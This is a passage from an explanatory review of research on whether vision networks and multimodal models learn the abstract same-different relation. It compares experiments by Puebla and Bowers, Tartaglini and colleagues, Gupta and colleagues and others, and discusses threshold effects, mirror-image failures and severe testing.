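| Trained on | Tested on outlines | Tested on characters | Tested on coloured shapes | Tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
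| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

After training on outlines, CLIP-ViT did almost as well on the other three kinds of object as on new outlines. Training on coloured shapes or photographs did not transfer to outlines at all. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the network compares colour and texture when it can, and learns to compare shape only when nothing else distinguishes the objects in the training images. They tested this on pairs of objects with the same colour and texture but different shapes. A CLIP-ViT trained on coloured shapes classified 89% of these pairs as "same", compared with 2% for one trained on plain grey silhouettes.

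A misplaced cut-off also contributed to the failures. The network trained on coloured shapes was only 55.4% accurate on characters, but its AUC was 0.91, so it usually rated "same" pairs higher than "different" ones. On outlines its AUC was only 0.62, so a better cut-off could not have helped much.

The captioned images were important. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored between 57% and 66% on the other three kinds of object after the same training on outlines. ResNet-50 improved from about 60% to between 82% and 87% when CLIP pretraining replaced ImageNet. CLIP's training set of 400 million images was much larger than ImageNet and probably more varied. Tartaglini and colleagues also suggest that captions with phrases such as "same" or "two of" may have helped, which recalls the chimpanzees that did better after learning symbols.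 They did not separate these explanations.

Four of the five runs trained on outlines scored close to 100% on the other three kinds of object, but the fifth did much worse on all of them. The runs differed only in the order of the training images. One bad run in five has little effect on a median, but it would lower the means that Puebla and Bowers report.

The objects in a "same" pair were identical in every pixel in these experiments too, so the networks might have used the same shortcut as ESBN. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore made 1,024 realistic images of pairs of 3D objects on a table, such as mugs and rubber ducks. They rotated each object separately, so that even two copies of one object differed in their pixels. CLIP-ViT reached a median accuracy of 80 to 90% on these images without further training, so it cannot have relied on exact matches, as ESBN did. But there were only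 16 objects, and they differed in colour and texture as well as shape, so the test does not show that the network compared shapes.

Another experiment makes a purely local comparison unlikely for outlines. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained CLIP-ViT on squares of random noise, it scored about 97% on coloured shapes and photographs but 50.3% on outlines. They suspect it had learned to check a few neighbouring pixels, which works for textured objects but not for thin lines on a blank background.

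Puebla and Bowers reply that CLIP-ViT fell short on seven of their 13 sets, and that Tartaglini and colleagues had tested it on only nine of the 13, leaving out four of the hardest. Tartaglini and colleagues included the missing four in their revised paper, where CLIP-ViT again did badly on them, and they attribute most of the errors to a standard for "same" that is too loose. Their results establish that a standard network can generalize sameness from outlines to photographs, a large change in appearance, but not that it can do so for every shape.

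### Training a network to adapt

The last proposal, *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, uses an existing network design without pretraining. Max Gupta and colleagues took the small convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues had found inadequate in 2018 and trained them on SVRT outlines and the nine other kinds of shape from the first simulation in Puebla and Bowers's 2022 study.

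With ordinary training on all ten kinds, networks with two, four and six convolutional layers mostly stayed at chance, even on new images of the kinds they had trained on. Gupta and colleagues then reused exactly the same images with a meta-learning method called MAML. It looks for good starting weights through many short episodes, each with one kind of shape:

1. The network starts the episode with its current weights, θ.
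2. It receives a support set of 4, 6, 8 or 10 labelled images, half of them "same" and half "different".
3. A copy of the network adjusts its weights to reduce its error on these images. The new weights are φ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is a step size of 0.01.
4. The adjusted copy judges three further images of the same kind, the query set.
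5. The method changes the original weights θ so that a copy adjusted in the same way would make smaller errors on the query set.

Ordinary training rewards a network for fitting the images it is given, whereas MAML rewards it for learning something from one set of images that also works on another. A detail of one arrow is unlikely to help with the next, so Gupta and colleagues expect MAML to favour the relation over such details.

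After 1,000 episodes with each kind of shape, the six-layer network was almost perfect on new images of all ten kinds. The two-layer network stayed at chance on most of them, so the method needs a certain depth. Gupta and colleagues then trained the six-layer network on nine kinds at a time and tested it on the tenth. It reached about 95% on every kind except arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Lines were the hardest, though the network was consistently above chance on them.

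How much this proves depends on whether the network received labelled examples of the tenth kind before the test. It very probably did, because Gupta and colleagues describe the network as training on an episode's labelled support set before it judges the query images, and they used the same settings to test the tenth kind. They do not explicitly say that this test included a support set, but without one the network would have skipped the adaptation step that MAML had prepared it for.

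If so, the network had an advantage that Puebla and Bowers's networks lacked. One small adjustment based on ten images or fewer could hardly teach a network sameness from scratch, so most of what it knew must have come from the other nine kinds of shape. But the adjustment could move a misplaced cut-off, one of the faults that lowered accuracy in the other studies. Gupta and colleagues could separate the two effects by testing the network without the support set, or by giving an ordinary ResNet the same few labelled images.

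The comparison with earlier work also needs care, because the relation network in Puebla and Bowers's 2022 study had already scored well on most kinds of shape left out of training. Meta-learning achieved high accuracy with a much smaller network and no pretraining, but lines and arrows were still among the hardest shapes.

Puebla and Bowers released their preprint before this result, so it contains no reply. Gupta and colleagues did not try the preprint's tests with rectangles, straight lines, connected squares or connected circles. They also did not try match-to-sample or either of the tasks that require comparing one relation with another.

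## What the disagreement turns on

Puebla and Bowers agree with Tartaglini and colleagues on much of what happens. In both groups' tests, CLIP-ViT generalizes sameness to some new kinds of shape but fails on others. The two groups disagree about what the failures mean.

### The relation or the shapes

Tartaglini and colleagues examined the errors of their CLIP-ViT trained on outlines. On Puebla and Bowers's nine main test sets, it had real trouble only with arrows and lines, and it classified every pair of lines as "same". It also made this error on the four harder sets. The table shows how often it answered "same" (the correct rate is 50%) and its average raw score for "same" on each type of pair.

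| Test shapes | How "different" shapes differ | Judged "same" | Score, "same" pairs | Score, "different" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | height or width | 99.97% | 3.82 | 3.45 |
| Straight lines | length | 99.98% | 3.81 | 3.61 |
| Connected squares | mirror images | 100% | 3.73 | 3.76 |
| Connected circles | mirror images | 99.95% | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Tartaglini and colleagues think the network compares its internal descriptions of the two shapes and answers "same" if they are similar enough. Two random outlines usually look very different, so a loose threshold works well in training. Two different rectangles look much more alike, so with the same threshold the network wrongly answers "same". To check this, they measured how similar the network's descriptions of different shapes were within each set. The shapes were clearly more alike than the training outlines in five sets, which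 were the four in the table and the set of lines. The network did badly on all five and almost perfectly on the rest, apart from arrows.

A stricter threshold would help with connected circles, where "same" pairs score well above "different" ones, but not with connected squares, where "different" pairs score slightly higher on average. In both sets, and in lines, the "different" shapes are mirror images of each other. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore built new test sets in which every "different" pair was an object and its left-right reflection. Accuracy fell from 97.7% to 51.6% on handwritten characters, from 96.7% to 51.8% on photographs and from 99.6% to 77.1% on outlines. The network was treating reflections as the same object. This may be because developers often add flipped copies of pictures to a network's pretraining images.

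This may not count as a failure to learn sameness. Puebla and Bowers define "same" as identical apart from position, but "different" pairs of random outlines almost never differ only by reflection or only in size, so a network that ignores reflection and size would fit the training images equally well. The test therefore partly measures which of two reasonable rules the network happened to learn.

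This can't be the whole explanation. Puebla and Bowers trained CLIP-ViT on nine kinds of shape, including lines, so the training data contained mirror images labelled "different". CLIP-ViT learned these nine kinds but still did clearly worse on the four new ones. Arrows also need another explanation. Tartaglini and colleagues suspect a perceptual problem, because the arrows sometimes overlap and telling them apart depends on which way identical triangles point along a line.

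Perception and comparison can fail separately. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of vision transformers that had learned to judge simple coloured shapes. Transformers move information around an image through components called attention heads. In CLIP-ViT, heads in the early layers mostly moved information within a single object, and later heads moved it between objects or into the background. A transformer trained from scratch had almost no heads that moved information within a single object.

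Lepori and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch with two extra objectives. One rewarded the network for storing shape and colour separately, and the other for attending within objects first and between them later. Puebla and Bowers call the two-pair task in the table second-order same-different, while Lepori and colleagues call it relational match-to-sample.

| Extra objective | Accuracy, one pair | Accuracy, two pairs |
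|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 54.4% |
| Attention in stages | 93.9% | 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | 94.1% |

Either objective was enough for single pairs, but the harder task needed both. Even with both, accuracy on two pairs fell to 77.4% when the shapes and colours appeared in new combinations. This may explain why RViT and SA-RN performed at chance on Puebla and Bowers's harder tasks even though they focused on the right shapes, since a network can locate a shape without representing it well or comparing it with others.

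A fairly easy experiment would test whether the network failed because the training images left the rule ambiguous or because it had not learned the relation. Researchers could add training images in which the two outlines differ only by reflection or only in size, label them "different", and test the network on rectangles and connected squares. High scores would mean that much of the earlier failure came from ambiguity in the training images. Low scores would support Puebla and Bowers's view that the network had not learned the relation.

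### The comparison with people and animals

Puebla and Bowers took their tasks from research on animals and children, but they didn't test either group on their images. We therefore can't tell from the study how far the networks fall short of human performance on, for example, two rectangles that differ slightly in height. People also usually get instructions. An experimenter can explain that a reflected shape counts as different, while a network has to work this out from labels. It would be fairer to show people labelled pairs of outlines without explaining the rule, and then score them on the same 13 sets.

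On the amount of training, the comparison looks bad for the networks. Puebla and Bowers used 196,000 images for relational match-to-sample and let GAMR go through them up to 200 times, a maximum of about 39 million presentations. The baboons that passed a version of this task needed at most 32,100 trials. Tartaglini and colleagues used 6,400 images for the same-different task and point out that infants under a year old generalise the relation from fewer than ten examples. (Those experiments measure how long infants look at a display, which is less demanding than the task that two-year-olds fail.)

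But these figures cover only what happens during the experiment. An infant arrives with months of visual experience and a visual system shaped by evolution. GAMR and OCRA started from random weights and were trained only on thin black outlines. CLIP-ViT had the advantage of pretraining, which clearly mattered, since the same design generalised far worse from outlines when pretrained on ImageNet instead. The low scores of the networks trained from scratch are therefore weaker evidence about what their designs could learn with richer experience.

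The errors may also resemble those of animals. The psychologist Jean-Rémy Hochmann has argued that many animals and children could pass same-different tests with a concept of "same" but none of "different". Tartaglini and colleagues see a parallel in CLIP-ViT, which nearly always answers "same" when it is wrong. This resemblance doesn't establish a shared cause, because a loose threshold for answering "same" would produce the same errors.

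### What the networks may lack

Puebla and Bowers think the networks can't represent a relation independently of the objects in it. Puebla made the same argument about language networks with Martin and Doumas in *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models* (2019). Suppose a fox is hunting a hen when a lynx arrives and eats the fox. To follow the story, you need an idea of "predator" that means the same thing for a fox and a lynx. You also need to be able to attach that idea to the fox, then detach it and attach "prey" instead, an ability cognitive scientists call dynamic binding.

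Puebla and colleagues trained two networks to answer questions about short stories. In one test, the characters Lois and Albert had appeared in other training stories, but never as the diners in a restaurant story. The networks then had to answer questions about a restaurant story in which, say, Lois tipped the waiter. Each network scored below chance on at least one of three such tests. Both networks were tiny by current standards, so the result is more useful today as an illustration of the argument than as evidence for it.

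For sameness, the equivalent would be one representation of "same" that applies to both a pair of circles and a pair of arrows. In the second-order task, the network would also have to attach "same" to the matching pair and "different" to the other.

DORA, a model that Puebla helped develop, uses timing to represent which object has which role. When it represents a tree as taller than a house, the units for "taller" fire just before those for "tree", and the units for "shorter" fire just before those for "house". Changing the order changes which object has which role without changing the representations of the roles or objects. *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (2018) tested DORA on problems where it had to match an object to one with the same role, even though another object looked more similar. DORA succeeded, and the experimenters repeated the test ten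 times with different pairs of learned relations. Doumas, Puebla, Martin and Hummel (2022) later reported that a version of DORA could transfer what it had learned from the video game Breakout to Pong.

Puebla and Bowers did not run DORA on their own tasks, so there is no direct comparison between it and GAMR or CLIP-ViT. They acknowledge that researchers have long considered binding by timing incompatible with the usual way of training deep networks. They suggest that networks using complex numbers, which can represent a phase as well as a strength, may avoid this problem.

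Lepori and colleagues' results challenge the claim that current designs can't represent relations separately. In the CLIP-ViT trained on two pairs, they found one direction in the network's internal vectors that stood for "same" and another for "different", whatever the shapes were. Adding the "different" direction to a "same" pair at one middle layer reliably made the network treat that pair as different. These directions are close to the separate representations of relations that Puebla and Bowers say are missing.

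The representation was only partly abstract, however. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the network's codes for shape or colour with artificial ones, its comparisons still worked well if the new codes were sums of familiar ones, less well if they were blends, and not at all if they were random. The network might therefore still fail on a kind of shape that it encodes in a very unfamiliar way.

Puebla and Bowers also propose that networks need to represent each shape as an arrangement of parts. Studies of human vision suggest that people do this even with simple outlines, which they seem to break into segments of roughly constant curvature. Slot attention groups regions by their features and has no component that relates an object's parts. This is consistent with its difficulty with arrows, where a "different" pair can consist of the same triangles and line arranged differently. If the proposal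 is right, adding a part-based description should raise scores on arrows and connected circles much more than on plain rectangles.

Even without these additions, separating objects can help. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, with a version that compresses its 256 vectors per image into seven slots. A second network used the output of one or the other to answer questions about rendered scenes. The test objects had combinations of properties, such as shape and material, that were absent from training. The table shows how many percentage points the slots gained or lost on one set of scenes.

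| Share of possible objects in training | Small answering network | Larger answering network |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +7.0 | −2.9 |
| 40% | +12.3 | +3.0 |
| 20% | +5.6 | +0.1 |

The slots helped most when the answering network was small. With a larger one, their advantage shrank to 3 points or less, and DINOv2's ordinary vectors did better when training covered the most objects. Slots also gave better results with fewer training images. Object separation may therefore help a smaller network learn from less data, but a large enough network with enough data may not need it.

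Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, connected slot-based networks to a language model and tested them on questions about photographs. FT-DINOSAUR, the best network at locating objects, answered 61.0% of questions correctly on a standard benchmark, while DINOSAURv2, which was worse at locating them, answered 63.8%. The best slot-based network scored 77.3% at choosing the right caption over a slightly altered one, below DINOv2's 82.1%. These results fit Puebla and Bowers's finding that a network can locate objects well and still reason poorly about them. But neither test isolates sameness, so the results can't show whether the networks reason poorly because they lack binding.

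### Larger models and harder tests

Most of the networks in this dispute are small or specialised. ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights and CLIP-ViT 86 million, while current multimodal models, which take both images and text, have billions. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, gave such models a variant of relational match-to-sample. They showed each model two sample images that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, along with a made-up name, and asked which of two further images the name applied to. One had new objects in the same pattern, and the other reused objects from the samples but broke the pattern.

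GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching pattern every time. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 43%, but these rates rose to 83% and 100% when the prompt asked them to think step by step. The test measures preference, since nothing in the prompt makes the other image wrong. GPT-5.4's rate dropped to 82.5% when the relation was equality of number.

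These models can evidently match relations between objects they haven't been shown in the samples, with no training on the task. It is less clear whether they would pass Puebla and Bowers's tests. The objects they matched were circles, triangles and squares in three colours and three sizes, so a model could describe each pattern in words and compare the descriptions. Minegishi and colleagues found signs that Gemma-4-26B, an open model, can do this. When they disabled its three most important heads for relations, its accuracy fell to chance if it answered directly but returned to 100% if it reasoned step by step. Two wobbly outlines are much harder to describe in words. Small random changes to the objects' colours and sizes also lowered the open models' scores, especially for the smaller models.

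Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, are more pessimistic, but their evidence is thin. In a class project at ETH Zurich, they tested one model with 4 billion weights, Qwen3-VL-4B, on arrows and positions, and did not test sameness. The model identified where an arrow pointed with 92.1% accuracy when the question named both shapes, but identified which shapes were connected with 51.2% accuracy. They conclude that such models lack true visual understanding, which is far too broad a claim to rest on one small model.

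Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, were very low at its release in 2025 and have risen sharply since. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Success on these puzzles counts against any general claim that neural networks can't work out abstract relations from a few examples. It doesn't settle the dispute about vision, because a model can receive the grids as rows of numbers, with each cell already separate and exact, while Puebla and Bowers's networks had to extract the shapes from pixels. Testing current multimodal models on their 13 test sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, would be a much more direct check.

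Puebla and Bowers want researchers to apply "severe testing" before they credit a network with human-like abilities. A severe test is one that the network would probably fail if it lacked the ability. By this standard, new outlines generated by the training procedure are a weak test, and arrows are a stronger one. In support, they cite earlier claims that were overturned. Several groups had claimed that networks storing properties such as shape and colour separately can handle new combinations of them, but Montero and colleagues found that performance plummeted on out-of-distribution images.

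Their other example is analogy in language models. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu had reported that large language models could solve analogy problems without training on them. One such problem asks what "ijkl" should become if "abcd" becomes "abce". Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave models similar problems with a shuffled alphabet, and performance fell. Puebla and Bowers treat this as a refutation. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that GPT-4 could solve the shuffled problems too if it could write and run code, and that its errors had come from difficulty counting positions in the alphabet.

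If that reply is right, Lewis and Mitchell's test was hard for a reason other than analogy. Tests that use arrows and mirror images may also be hard for reasons other than the relation they are meant to test. A severe test therefore needs a control for the other skills it requires, like the left-right task Puebla and Bowers used in 2022. Researchers could also test whether a network can tell a left-facing shape from its reflection when each appears alone. If it can't, its errors on mirror-image pairs are weak evidence about whether it understands "same".
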